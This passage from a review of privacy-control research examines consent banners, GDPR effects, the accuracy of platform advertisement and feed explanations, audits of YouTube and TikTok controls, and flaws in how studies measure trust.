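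The size of the effect is less certain than "nearly twice as effective" suggests. In a simpler model that averages each campaign's daily results, the gain was 0.024 percentage points, compared with an average click rate of 0.023 per cent. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.004 to 0.044 percentage points, so the click rate could have risen by only a sixth or almost tripled. The estimated rate for the untargeted advertisement also doubled, from a very low base, so something other than the settings may have made Facebook users more willing to click. However, Tucker treats that advertisement's performance as unchanged, and a single campaign is weak evidence.

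### Other causes of the Facebook result

Tucker checked several alternative explanations. The correlation between clicks and new followers of the charity's page was 0.97 before the change and 0.96 afterwards. If users had clicked out of curiosity about how the charity knew their college, fewer of those clicks would have led people to follow the page. The price of a click fell by only 3 per cent, which could be chance. It should have dropped more if rival advertisers had left Facebook because of bad publicity. The make-up of Facebook's audience hardly changed. In the working paper, Tucker also repeated the analysis as if the settings had changed earlier in May and found no jump in clicks around that date.

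The pattern across groups also fits a privacy explanation. The gain was larger when the advertisement mentioned something unusual, such as a celebrity with few fans. By a rough extrapolation, it disappeared for audiences above 243,000. People may feel more exposed when a stranger knows about a rare interest than about a common one, such as liking Oprah Winfrey. The gain was also larger in groups whose friends more often opted out of appearing in advertisements, but Tucker collected those opt-out figures two years later and had to assume that people resemble their friends.

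A harder problem is that the charity randomised the advertisements but not the settings. Every user got the settings in the same week, so anything else that affected personalised advertisements that week would have affected all 39 groups. On 12 May, the *New York Times* had called Facebook's privacy options "a bewildering tangle", which set off a wave of hostile coverage, so almost all of the "before" period fell during a scandal. Personalised advertisements may have done unusually badly during the scandal and recovered once it passed.

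Comparing personalized advertisements with generic ones does not remove this problem, because stories about Facebook's misuse of data should do the most harm to advertisements that visibly use data. Tucker therefore let the effect of press coverage and Google searches differ between the two kinds of advertisement. The estimated gain fell from 0.024 to 0.017 points but remained statistically significant. These adjustments can account for the amount of press coverage better than for whether users felt that Facebook had finally listened.

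Tucker accepts that the estimate combines the effect of greater control with other benefits of the announcement, including higher trust in Facebook. The data do not show whether anyone who clicked had opened the new settings. An online survey in the same article varied perceived control more directly, and people who felt in control resisted very personal advertisements less. This makes control a more plausible cause, but the field result concerns clicks and does not show that users told Facebook anything more. If the announcement reassured users, it did so about a use of data that had not changed.

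### Asking telecom customers for permission

In *Consumer Consent and Firm Targeting After GDPR*, Godinho de Matos and Adjerid (2022) studied how a telecommunications company with operations in Europe responded to the stricter consent rules. The company randomly assigned customers to receive an email requesting consent under the new standard or to a comparison group that received it later. Customers could decide separately about different types of data and different uses.

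Once the company had asked in this way, more customers gave permission for several types of data and use. Most remained reluctant about sensitive information and about uses that had little to do with the service. The company then sold more, got better results from its marketing and tied more customers into contracts. Godinho de Matos and Adjerid attribute these gains to targeted marketing, which the company could now send to more of the households likely to respond.

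This is stronger evidence than the Facebook study that a consent request can increase the supply of data, but weaker evidence that control did so by making customers more trusting. Under an opt-in rule, a company has no permission from people it has never asked, and some of them will agree to almost any request. Suppose 300 of 1,000 customers have already given permission. The company writes to everyone, 200 of the other 700 agree, and 50 of the original 300 withdraw. Permissions rise from 300 to 450 even though nobody's opinion of the company has changed.

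The comparison group had not yet received its email, so the experiment measures the effect of asking now rather than later. To isolate the effect of control, the company would have had to ask both groups at the same time, giving one group separate choices and the other a single yes or no. Longer contracts are also a doubtful sign of trust. Some customers will have welcomed a good offer, while others may have signed up because the company had become better at finding people likely to accept.

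### Small rewards and small obstacles

Customers who fill in a consent form carefully may give their data away for very little in another setting. Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017) tested this in *The Digital Privacy Paradox* with MIT students who were choosing digital wallets (programs for holding digital currency). The students had said how much they cared about privacy, so the researchers could compare those answers with the students' choices.

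Offering some students free pizza for their friends' email addresses sharply reduced the share who protected their friends' privacy. Students also chose among digital wallets that differed in how far they exposed transactions to companies, the public and the government. The researchers listed the wallets in random order, and a wallet's place on the list affected whether students adopted it, often against their stated preferences. In a third test, reading reassuring information about privacy that was irrelevant to the risk made students less likely to avoid surveillance.

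Stanford News (2017) quotes Athey as saying that people seem unwilling to take "even very small actions to preserve their privacy". The pizza result alone does not justify such a general conclusion. The students were giving away their friends' email addresses, which fellow students could probably find anyway, and any harm would have fallen on the friends. In terms of the privacy calculus, the benefit of a free pizza may well outweigh the harm that a student expects from revealing a university email address, but the same student could still refuse to sell a medical record.

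The effect of wallet order is harder to explain as a sensible bargain, because a student who prefers to hide transactions from the government should want the same wallet whether it is listed first or fourth. In *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, the version published in *MIS Quarterly*, Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026) add that more information about the trade-offs did not bring choices closer to stated preferences. They doubt that notice and choice are effective safeguards. The students had real control over what they released, but a company that arranged the list would also have had some influence over it.

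### When users can stop the flow

Other controls have reduced the data that companies receive. In April 2021, Apple began to require iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. Until then, apps could track people unless they found a setting and turned tracking off. The new prompt offered two options, and many people chose "Ask App Not to Track". Meta told investors in February 2022 that it expected Apple's changes to cost it about $10 billion that year.

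Asking for permission reduced the supply of data in Apple's case but increased it in the telecom company's, most likely because they started from different positions. The telecom company lacked permission from many customers and could gain it by asking, while app companies already had most users' data and could only lose access by asking. The permission boxes in the control paradox experiments and the mobile game's settings differed in the same way.

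Even a simple count of refusals depends on which users it includes. iPhone users can turn off all tracking requests at once, so that apps no longer prompt them. Suppose that 200 of an app's 1,000 users have done this, and 300 of the other 800 tap "Allow". The consent rate is then 37.5 per cent among users who saw the prompt, but 30 per cent among all users. The higher figure is accurate, but it excludes the users who were surest that they didn't want to be tracked.

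The GDPR gave many internet users a similar chance to refuse. *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2020) used records from a company that predicts what visitors to travel websites will buy. The number of consumers the company could observe fell by 12.5 per cent when the opt-in requirement took effect. Those who remained were trackable for longer and worth more to advertisers on average, which partly offset the loss.

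The share of people who refused may differ from that 12.5 per cent fall, because the company recognises visitors by cookies, small files in their browsers, and counts someone who deletes them as a new person on each visit. If ten people each visit a site four times, and two of them delete their cookies after every visit, the company sees 16 consumers: eight who keep their cookies and eight who are really the other two. If those two then refuse tracking, the count falls by half, to eight, although only a fifth of the people refused.

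The example also shows why the remaining consumers look more valuable. The average record covered 2.5 visits before the refusals and four afterwards. Aridor and colleagues argue that people who protect their privacy by opting out therefore make everyone else easier to predict. Self-selection may also contribute, since people who like a travel site are probably more willing to use it and accept its cookies. If so, data collected by consent may over-represent more trusting users, and a researcher who studies only those data will overestimate how content people are.

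Goldberg and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem in records from Adobe Analytics, which websites use to count visits and sales. Recorded activity from EU users fell by about 12 per cent after the GDPR. The researchers could not observe which users had stopped visiting or buying and which had only stopped letting Adobe count them, but they estimated that real page views and revenue fell by at least about 0.5 per cent. Most of the recorded fall could therefore come from people who kept using the same websites without being measured, and whose trust in those websites may not have changed.

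### How design changes the consent rate

Publishers have a financial reason to want users to accept tracking. *GDPR Impact*, by Skiera, Miller and colleagues, cites evidence that advertising prices are 40 to 50 per cent lower for users whom advertisers cannot track. A typical banner puts "accept all" on its first screen and the option to refuse on a second, behind a button marked "settings", so refusing takes more work than agreeing.

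In a field experiment with 40 participants, removing the opt-out button from the first screen of a consent notice raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Putting more detailed choices on that screen lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Whether the notice was a strip or blocked the whole page made no difference. The sample was small, but the effect of removing the opt-out button is large enough to raise a company's consent rate from below half to above half.

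Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) ran a much larger study, *(Un)informed Consent*, with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. Visitors accepted tracking more often when they had a yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow each category or company separately. Nudges such as preselected boxes also had a large effect. The researchers estimated that fewer than 0.1 per cent of visitors would actively consent to third-party cookies if the notice had nothing preselected and asked about each purpose.

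The 0.1 per cent figure does not measure trust, because most visitors to a website want to reach the page and many ignore any notice that lets them. The site then records consent if the box was preselected and refusal if it was empty. Some banners offer no choice. Utz and colleagues cite 2019 research that found no opt-out of any kind on 80 per cent of popular EU websites.

People may also agree to something they do not want. Machuletz and Böhme (2019) showed 150 students different consent dialogs. Students who saw a highlighted button that selected every purpose for using their data accepted more purposes and were worse at remembering what they had chosen. When reminded of their choice, they regretted it more often and found the dialog more deceptive than the other students did. Such a button would raise a website's consent rate but lower some visitors' opinion of the site. Whether the dialog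 listed one purpose or three made no reliable difference.

Newer experiments cover many websites, so their results are less likely to reflect one site's visitors or reputation. *Designing Consent* (Lin, 2026) reports a field experiment that randomised the cookie banners people saw as they browsed thousands of websites for a week. In related work, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) used a browser extension to change cookie banners. When accepting and refusing were equally easy, people accepted all cookies more than half the time. Hiding an option behind an extra click changed their choices considerably, while colours and other visual manipulations had smaller effects.

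Larger and better-known companies obtained slightly more consent in that study, though a company's reputation mattered less than one extra click. The difference between companies is closer to a measure of trust, because the extension controlled the design and let the company vary. But people may accept cookies from a well-known shop because they expect to return and want it to remember their basket, which is not quite trust.

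The wording of a consent request can itself affect whether people agree. When the GDPR took effect, many companies emailed their customers to renew permission for marketing. *The Race for Data* (D'Assergio, Manchanda and colleagues, 2024) studies these messages. A 2022 version of the work sorted 1,506 of them: 35 per cent only informed customers, 29 per cent tried to persuade them, for example with discounts, and 20 per cent did both. In a field experiment the researchers ran with a European company, persuasion raised the share of customers who opted in, and adding information raised it further.

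How much personal data customers shared did not differ reliably between the emails. A customer can accept a newsletter to get a discount and still leave the date of birth blank. The experiment is mildly encouraging for explanation, since adding information to persuasion did not put people off. But the information came with an offer, so the experiment does not show that information alone would have worked as well.

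### Requests to keep or delete data

Most consent requests concern data that the company does not yet have. Privacy laws also let people ask a company to delete data they have already given, and the company can ask them either which items to delete or which items it may keep. Kumar and colleagues compared these two requests with an ordinary request to provide data. Most of their experiments used online scenarios and so are not field evidence, but they test a choice that real companies have to design.

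| | Provide | Delete | Keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who said they had carried out the action themselves | 97.3% | 83.6% | 33.9% |
| Average willingness to share, four studies combined | 2.89 | 2.73 | 2.22 |
| Share of the requested data that people gave or left | 27.8% | 24.7% | 16.1% |

Users shared the least data when the company asked to keep it. Kumar and colleagues explain this by "enactment autonomy", the ability to carry out a decision oneself. Users can type in a birth date themselves, but they depend on the company to keep it. This dependence may make them feel more vulnerable and hold back more data to compensate.

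Their own figures give this explanation a small part. In a study that 385 people completed, those who received a delete request scored 1.62 points higher on enactment autonomy than those who received a keep request. Each point of autonomy was associated with 0.08 points less vulnerability, and each point of vulnerability with 0.36 points less willingness to share. Multiplying the three gives

1.62 × 0.08 × 0.36 ≈ 0.05 points

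The total difference in willingness was 0.93 points, so the proposed mechanism accounts for about a twentieth of it. The researchers also analysed only the 81 per cent of people who correctly identified the request they had read. If the keep request confused more people than the other requests did, the remaining groups were no longer quite comparable.

Average willingness to provide data for the first time fell from 3.58 to 2.76 when people were told that an outside company might receive it, but willingness to keep data with the company, or to leave it undeleted, did not reliably fall. Kumar and colleagues think that people who already feel vulnerable notice an added threat less. If so, users of a sleep app would notice its partners more at set-up than when the app later asks about old records.

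The last experiment used real answers from seventy students, who responded to 23 questions and later chose either which answers to delete or which to keep. When the recipients were their parents, 32 of the 35 students asked what to delete shared their information, compared with 5 of the 31 asked what to keep. For health professionals the figures were 63 and 55 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect on sharing with parents is very large for a change in wording. If untouched answers were kept in the first group and deleted in the second, inertia could have produced much of the effect, as it does with defaults in cookie banners.

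Kumar and colleagues suggest that asking people what data to delete might build trust while companies lose little data, but they did not measure trust. Their results also point to a more self-interested reason for companies to ask this way. Under a law that gives people the right to delete their data, companies may keep about 50% more data if they ask "What should we delete?" instead of "What may we keep?"

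### Studies that measured trust

Regulators hoped that the GDPR would make people trust those who collect their data. Bauer, Gerdon and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Did the GDPR increase trust in data collectors?* They surveyed the same people in Germany around May 2018, when the law took effect, and ran an experiment in which some participants read information about it. Neither the survey nor the experiment supported the idea that the law had raised trust.

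The two methods partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Surveys from before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018 cannot separate the law's effect from that of other news, such as the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook data that spring. Randomly assigning people to read a paragraph about their new rights removes that problem, but reading about rights is very different from using them. Neither method can detect a change that takes years, such as people coming to trust the law only after regulators have fined companies they know.

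People may not have felt that the law gave them much more control. Presthus and Sørum surveyed Norwegian students every year from 2018 to 2020 and found no increase in perceived control over personal data or in general awareness of privacy. They questioned different students each year, and students are not typical of the public. Still, if the law did not make people feel more in control, its failure to raise trust is weak evidence about whether feeling more in control would raise it.

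Companies did change how they handled data after the GDPR took effect. Demirer and colleagues (2023) found in records from Microsoft's cloud service that, in the regulation's second year, EU firms stored 26 per cent less data and did 15 per cent less computing than if they had followed the trend of comparable US firms. Holding less data gives hackers less to steal, so some firms may have come to deserve more trust without receiving it, because users cannot easily notice that a company has stopped storing something.

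*Data Privacy* (Martin, Borah and Palmatier, 2017) combined experiments, a study of breaches affecting 414 public companies and a survey of customers of 15 firms. In the experiments, people felt more violated and less trusting merely on learning that a company had access to their personal data. Across the three studies, transparency and control reduced the harm from this sense of vulnerability.

For the breaches, the researchers used an event study of share prices, which compares a company's return after the news with the return expected from the wider market's movements. Breached companies lost value, but those whose privacy policies offered more transparency and control lost less. This is a rare result in which openness and control appear to help companies after a breach, but companies choose their own privacy policies. A company that writes a clear policy may also have better security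 staff, apologise faster and face fewer lawsuits, and investors could value all of that whether or not customers had ever read the policy.

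## How explanations and controls work in live products

A company can publish an open privacy policy and still build a product that works differently. Users can't check the product's explanations or easily see what its controls do, so researchers have audited live products to find out whether the explanations are accurate, how many people use the controls, and what changes when they do.

### Checking explanations by buying advertisements

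To check whether a platform accurately explains why someone saw an advertisement, researchers need to know the real reason. In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018) knew it because they placed advertisements on Facebook themselves, choosing the audience by attributes such as age, interests or shopping habits. They targeted 35 volunteers, whose browsers ran an extension that recorded each advertisement and the text behind Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" button. Of 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one volunteer, and for these the researchers could compare Facebook's explanations with the targeting they had chosen.

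In 79 tests, the researchers targeted ads at people who had two or three specific attributes, but Facebook's explanations never showed more than one. When the attributes were of the same kind, such as two interests, Facebook showed the more common one. For example, when an ad targeted people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million), the explanation mentioned only video games. A dishonest advertiser could hide its use of a sensitive interest by pairing it with a very common one, because the explanation would mention only the common one.

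Facebook also suggested reasons that did not apply. In 65 tests the researchers chose no location, yet every explanation stated that the researchers might want to reach people in the reader's location. When they used an attribute from the data broker Acxiom, the explanation named Acxiom but not the attribute. For other advertisers, that attribute could be a person's income.

The volunteers were mostly colleagues and relatives of the researchers, but this matters little here because one advertisement with a missing attribute shows that Facebook's explanations are not always complete. The study can't show how often ordinary advertisements have incomplete explanations, because many advertisers may choose only one attribute.

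The audit also affects how to interpret Kim and colleagues' study of real Facebook advertisements, in which people responded better when the explanation listed acceptable sources of data. If Facebook was still leaving attributes out of its explanations, some participants were reacting to an explanation that made the targeting seem more acceptable than it was.

Since then, Facebook's owner, Meta, has encouraged advertisers to let AI find their audience. Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, collected 3,868 advertisements from 201 Facebook users. For 67 per cent of the advertisements for local services, such as a nearby clinic or houses for sale, the explanation listed only broad facts such as the user's age, gender, language or presence in the United States.

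Such an explanation may accurately describe what the advertiser chose, but it is of little use to the reader if an algorithm made the choice that mattered. Castleman and Korolova could not see which advertisers had used Meta's AI tools, so this cause is likely but unproven.

Some of TikTok's explanations were false. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) ran automated accounts and compared TikTok's reasons for recommending videos with what the accounts had done. One account had never posted a comment, but TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34 per cent of the videos it recommended to that account.

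The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish a statement about their recommender systems, but a platform can do this without giving users a way to check the statement. *Behind the Feed* (2026) catalogued 210 labels, explanations and settings on six large platforms. Users could often see that a platform had made a decision about them but had few ways to verify or contest it, especially when it was a recommendation. The catalogue did not cover accuracy, so it would have counted a false explanation like TikTok's as transparency.

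### What people do with their own records

Since 2016, Google's My Activity page has let people see their searches, videos and map use, delete records, and turn off collection. In *Are Privacy Dashboards Good for End Users?*, Farke, Balash and colleagues (2021) asked 153 Americans how concerned they were about Google's data collection. Participants then explored their own page for two minutes, answered questions about up to nine of their records, some of them 18 months old, and rated their concern again.

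Concern fell for 40 per cent of participants, rose for 15 per cent and stayed the same for the rest. Participants also thought they benefited from the data collection more often. This is surprising, because 35 per cent had just said that the page held more data than they expected. Farke, Balash and colleagues describe the result as contrary to expectations in a later paper, *How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?* (2024).

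The study had no comparison group that answered twice without seeing the page. Someone who starts at the top of a scale can only stay there or move down, so some of the fall might have happened even without the page. People's reasons changed less than their ratings. The share who described a privacy concern fell only from 52 to 47 per cent, and the share worried about the amount of data rose from 10 to 14 per cent.

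My Activity shows raw records but not what Google infers from them, and people may feel relieved partly because they don't see those inferences. A fifth of participants suspected that Google kept more than it showed them.

The study compared concern and perceived benefit before and after the visit, but not trust. Its abstract still concludes that such tools "garner trust", and Ruhr-Universität Bochum titled its press release *Transparent data collection increases trust among users* (2021). Later researchers have cited the study as evidence that dashboards strengthen trust. This conclusion goes beyond the measurements, because a person can worry less about data collection because they find it useful or have given up resisting it.

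The study took place about five years after Google launched My Activity, but only 36 per cent of participants had visited it before. After seeing it, 25 per cent planned to use Google's products differently, though the researchers did not check whether they did.

Many people are also unfamiliar with requesting a copy of their data. Borem, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Data Subjects' Reactions to Exercising Their Right of Access*, paid 33 people in several countries to request their data from Amazon, Facebook, Google, Spotify or Uber. Twelve had downloaded their data from a platform before. Both figures come from people who take part in online studies, who may use these tools more than the general public does. The companies could publish usage rates from their own records.

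Before opening the files, participants wrote down what they hoped to learn. Afterwards, they reported whether they had found out.

| Type of question | Asked | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the files include their location | 13 | 11 |
| Whether the company sells or shares their data | 17 | 10 |
| How the company runs its business | 15 | 5 |
| Totals, such as hours spent on the service | 8 | 0 |

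The files showed what a company had collected more clearly than what it did with the data. The answers people found were not always reliable. Two Facebook users asked whether the company sold their data, and one concluded that it did while the other could not tell. Questions about totals went unanswered because the companies supplied raw records without adding them up.

Some people felt nostalgic as they rediscovered old activities, while others were shocked to find data they thought they had deleted. They may have misremembered or misunderstood what a delete button covered, so this does not prove that a company ignored them, but without the files they would have had no reason to check. Many people wanted the company to erase some of the data.

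Companies can also make it hard for people to request their data. Löbel, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Access Your Data… If You Can*, examined 166 popular websites and found designs that hindered access requests on 68 per cent of them. *Setting the Course but Forgetting to Steer* (2026), a study of how Instagram, TikTok and YouTube comply with the GDPR's right of access, calls for clearer guidance and stricter enforcement. Low use of a right therefore doesn't show that people have no interest in it.

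### Comparing accounts that use a control with accounts that do not

A user who clicks "Not interested" on a video and then sees fewer like it can't be sure that the click caused the change. The platform may have run out of similar videos, or the user may have started watching something else. Auditors therefore compare accounts that use the control with similar accounts that don't, over the same period.

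For *Meager and inadequate* (2022), Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, randomly assigned volunteers to two groups. All of them installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. For one group, the button sent YouTube one of four signals available in YouTube's own menus, while for the other it sent nothing. People in both groups pressed the button on videos they disliked, so the second group showed how often YouTube would have recommended similar videos anyway.

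Research assistants judged more than 44,000 pairs of videos to see whether a recommended video resembled one the user had rejected. Mozilla's summary, *Does this button work?*, reports that "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 per cent of the unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history 29 per cent, "Dislike" 12 per cent and "Not interested" 11 per cent.

Mozilla called the controls inadequate and asked readers to sign a petition. Its numbers are more useful than its verdict, because whether a button is adequate depends on what it is meant to do. "Don't recommend channel" is meant to block only one channel. Recommendations from the rejected channel fell from about 0.4 to 0.1 per cent of the total, which is a large reduction but not the complete block that the name implies.

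A YouTube spokesperson, quoted in Bonggolto's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*, objected that the study ignored how the company's systems work. Mozilla had conceded part of this in *Quantitative study*, its account of the method, acknowledging that it is not obvious that rejecting one video should hide a whole subject, and that some people may have gone on to watch similar videos.

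In the same records, most people who had a new button never pressed it, although they had installed the extension themselves. Volunteers had a one-in-six chance of getting no new button, so about 19,000 of the 22,722 had one, and 6,147 of those, roughly a third, used it at least once. People also gave more feedback when it was more convenient. Excluding the heaviest users, people with the one-click button gave feedback 50 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 23 times for those who had only YouTube's menus.

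### Cloned accounts on TikTok

Two groups of real people always differ a little. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, removed most of that difference by copying accounts. They gave an automated TikTok account a simulated interest in cooking by having it watch every cooking video in its feed. They then recorded the messages the app sent to TikTok about this activity and replayed them from new accounts. TikTok treated the new accounts as if they had watched the same videos.

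Cooking videos then made up 30.5 per cent of the feed for copied accounts that kept watching them, 16 per cent for those that skipped them, and 4.75 per cent for those that marked each one "Not Interested". The last figure was not reliably different from the share for an account that had never shown any interest in cooking. The button therefore worked well, although TikTok hides it in the share menu or behind a long press.

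The button's effect did not always last. The researchers ran 15 longer trials on cooking, fitness and sports betting, in which some accounts stopped pressing the button and began watching videos on the subject again. In five trials, these accounts then received reliably more of those videos than matching accounts that kept pressing it. The same happened in 11 of the 15 trials among accounts that had only skipped the videos. This may be welcome to someone who has regained an interest in cooking but not to someone trying to give up betting.

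"Not interested" appears far less effective in Mozilla's study than in this one, possibly because the platforms differ, but possibly also because it was used less often. Mozilla's volunteers who rejected any videos rejected about five each on average, while the TikTok accounts rejected every cooking video they recognised, which few people would do. Kaplan and colleagues accept that real users, who also like, share and follow, may have less success.

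These findings may also go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits of the platform were hard to reproduce and that their results held only for a short time. Platforms can change a recommender system at any time without changing the labels on its controls.

### A control with an uncertain effect

Castleman and Korolova also tested Facebook's "See less" setting, which is supposed to reduce advertisements on a chosen topic. They asked randomly selected participants to use it for either parenting or body weight control, and 74 did. The table shows the average share of related advertisements, counting partly related ones as half.

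| Topic and group | Before | One week after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parenting, used "See less" | 16.3% | 13.9% | −2.4 |
| Parenting, did not | 13.0% | 19.1% | +6.1 |
| Body weight, used "See less" | 3.8% | 11.4% | +7.6 |
| Body weight, did not | 2.9% | 16.1% | +13.2 |

Related advertisements became more common in three of the four groups, partly because the researchers had asked people who saw none to visit relevant companies' websites. For body weight, the increase was 5.6 percentage points smaller among people who used the setting than among those who did not. For parenting, the gap was 8.5 points. Without a comparison group, the body weight setting would have appeared to backfire, because related advertisements increased even among people who used it.

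Neither difference was statistically significant, and Castleman and Korolova call the setting ineffective. Many related advertisements still appeared, so the setting did not block them completely. But each person supplied only seven or eight advertisements per round, so the study could easily have missed a useful reduction.

The setting may also work less well for some people. Among participants who applied it to parenting, related advertisements rose slightly for women aged 25 to 45 and fell sharply for everyone else. After the researchers corrected for multiple tests, this difference was only weakly significant. If it is real, Facebook's algorithm may give more weight to a user's age and sex than to their request.

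### Memory, training and connected accounts

Depending on the product, users of AI assistants may be able to delete what the assistant remembers, keep their conversations out of training data, or choose which of their other accounts it can access. Independent tests of these controls are much harder to find than tests of controls for feeds and advertisements.

The closest evidence is about an older kind of assistant. *Understanding and Improving Usability of Data Dashboards for Simplified Privacy Control* showed people a sample of what Google's voice assistant had stored about them. Most had only a superficial idea of what it collected, and participants were uncomfortable sharing 17.7 per cent of the items they saw with Google. They found My Activity, Google's data dashboard, useful, but it had not helped long-time users manage their privacy effectively.

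Pointing people to even one sensitive item made the dashboard much more usable. This may help explain why concern fell in the study by Farke and colleagues, whose participants scrolled past about 100 records in two minutes. If most were trivial, participants could easily have missed an embarrassing one. An assistant's memory page could have the same problem, particularly if it condenses months of conversation into a summary, as OpenAI's newer version does.

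Auditors could adapt the cloning method to test whether deleting a memory works. They would give two new accounts identical conversations, including one about a knee operation, delete that memory from only one account, and ask both assistants for an exercise routine. They would repeat this with many pairs of accounts, because assistants' answers vary anyway. The deletion would have failed if both assistants left out running equally often, and more often than an assistant on an account where the operation was never mentioned.

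Outside auditors can also test an assistant's access to connected accounts. They could put an invented flight booking in a test inbox, tell the assistant not to read email, and see whether it later plans around the flight. As with Andreou and colleagues' advertisements, this would work because the auditors would have created the facts themselves.

An opt-out from training is harder to check. A model learns from so much text that it may never repeat a planted sentence, even if the company trained on it. A proper check would require access to the company's training records, so users depend on the kind of outside audit that Müller recommended.

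People are adopting personal agents without waiting for such checks. In October 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, Meta's agent, in a month and a half, the broadcaster CNA reported. The figure does not show how many of them connected their email, what information they withheld from the agent, or whether they trusted Meta.

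### Misplaced trust and misplaced doubt

Facebook may tell people that they saw an advertisement because they are interested in video games, when the advertiser also selected them for something more sensitive. If this explanation makes them trust Facebook more, that trust is misplaced, even if the explanation is true. Trust is also misplaced when people browse more freely because they have used a setting that does not work. None of these audits measured how much trust people gained in this way, but without audits, experiments on users' reactions can't show whether the trust is deserved.

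Users can also doubt controls that have an effect. Some TikTok users believe that "Not Interested" does nothing, although it worked in tests by Kaplan and colleagues. All four YouTube signals had some effect, but according to DataEthics.eu's *Investigation Shows That YouTube's User Controls are Ineffective*, people did not trust the controls, and one person told Mozilla that "nothing changed".

Mozilla estimated that about 23 in every 1,000 recommendations resembled a rejected video when YouTube received no feedback. If "Dislike" prevents 12 per cent of these, about 20 remain, a difference users would not notice while browsing. They can judge how far to trust such a button only if someone else compares recommendations with and without it and publishes the result. They could then rely on "Don't recommend channel" to block most videos from a channel they dislike, but not videos on the same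 subject from other channels.

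## Weaknesses in how the studies are designed

Most researchers measure trust by asking people about it, because trust is harder to count than the recommendations Mozilla used to test YouTube's buttons. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite an estimate that 89 per cent of publications measure trust in AI by questionnaire. The results of those studies therefore depend on how well the questions measure trust.

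### What a trust score measures

Researchers often do not define trust. *A Systematic Literature Review of User Trust in AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) found an explicit definition in only 7 of 23 studies. According to *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), researchers who do define trust do not properly build the definition into their experiments. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two conferences on AI and society, found that researchers confuse measuring trust with measuring trustworthiness.

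Scharowski and colleagues tested the most widely used trust questionnaire, which Jian and colleagues developed for automation more than 20 years ago. Seven of its 12 statements express trust, such as "I am confident in the AI", and five express distrust. Many researchers reverse the distrust scores and average all 12, which makes sense only if distrust is the same thing as low trust. To check this, Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 Americans two videos each, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. The AI worked well in one video and failed in the other. Separate scores for trust and distrust fitted the answers much better than a single score did. The correlation between the two was -0.70, so people who scored high on one usually, but not always, scored low on the other.

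A single score can therefore mislead. Suppose an explanation lowers distrust by 0.6 points and leaves trust unchanged. The 12-item average rises by 5/12 × 0.6, or 0.25 points, and the researcher reports an increase in trust.

People did give much higher trust scores on the questionnaire to the AI that worked, and whether the AI worked or failed accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in scores. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) reports that scores on two scales tested by McGrath and colleagues, one with 12 items and one with three, also varied with differences in trustworthiness.

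The videos varied only how well the AI performed. The bad chatbot said that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. These examples don't show whether questionnaire scores would differ between a company that protects medication records and one that sells them. Researchers who study data sharing should ask separately whether people trust an app's results and whether they trust the company with their answers.

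### Saying yes and handing over data

People may also say they would share data and then not do it. Researchers asked smartphone owners among 2,086 survey participants to donate records of their physical activity. Of the 606 people who said they were willing, 354 started and 256 (about 42%) succeeded. Reluctance may not explain the whole gap, because some of the 98 who started but did not finish may have found the process too difficult.

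Overstated willingness to share data matters less when researchers compare two groups, since both are likely to overstate it. But the difference between the groups can still be smaller in actual sharing than in stated willingness. Suppose 60 per cent of people say they would share data without an explanation and 70 per cent say they would with one. If 42 per cent of the willing in each group follow through, about 25 and 29 per cent actually share. A study large enough to detect the 10-point gap in stated willingness could easily miss the 4-point gap in actual sharing.

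Stated willingness is still informative. *Explaining the privacy paradox*, a systematic review (Gerber, Gerber and Volkamer, 2018), lists intentions and willingness to disclose among the strong predictors of privacy behaviour. A researcher can reasonably use willingness to choose which explanations to test further, but not to estimate how much more data people would share if given an explanation.

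### What "no explanation" means

The measured effect of an explanation depends on what the comparison group sees, which may be nothing, a vague notice, or a statement that nobody can explain the system. In the SleepOptima experiment, the opaque-AI group read that people could not follow the AI's reasoning, which is closer to a warning than to no explanation.

Suppose that people who read a clear explanation rate their trust at 4.5 out of 7. The same explanation can then appear useless, harmful or helpful:

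| What the comparison group reads | Its average trust | Apparent effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5 | None |
| A vague, friendly notice | 4.7 | −0.2 |
| A statement that nobody can explain the system | 4.0 | +0.5 |

Something similar happened in *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), which asked 189 people to choose the best age for imaginary Americans to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. Everyone saw the correct answers to ten practice problems. One group also received useful explanations, such as that someone with a long lifespan should claim later. Another received empty ones, such as that the best age gives the most benefits in the long run, and a third received none.

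In a test afterwards, the average error was 2.52 years after useful explanations, 3.05 after empty ones and 2.87 after none. Useful explanations were reliably better than empty ones, but their advantage over no explanation could have been due to chance. A study with only one of these comparison groups might have reported a clear success or a failure, depending on which one it used. On another measure, the bonuses people earned for accuracy, useful explanations were reliably better than both. People were about equally satisfied with the AI assistant whether its explanations were useful or empty, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the difference in what they learned.

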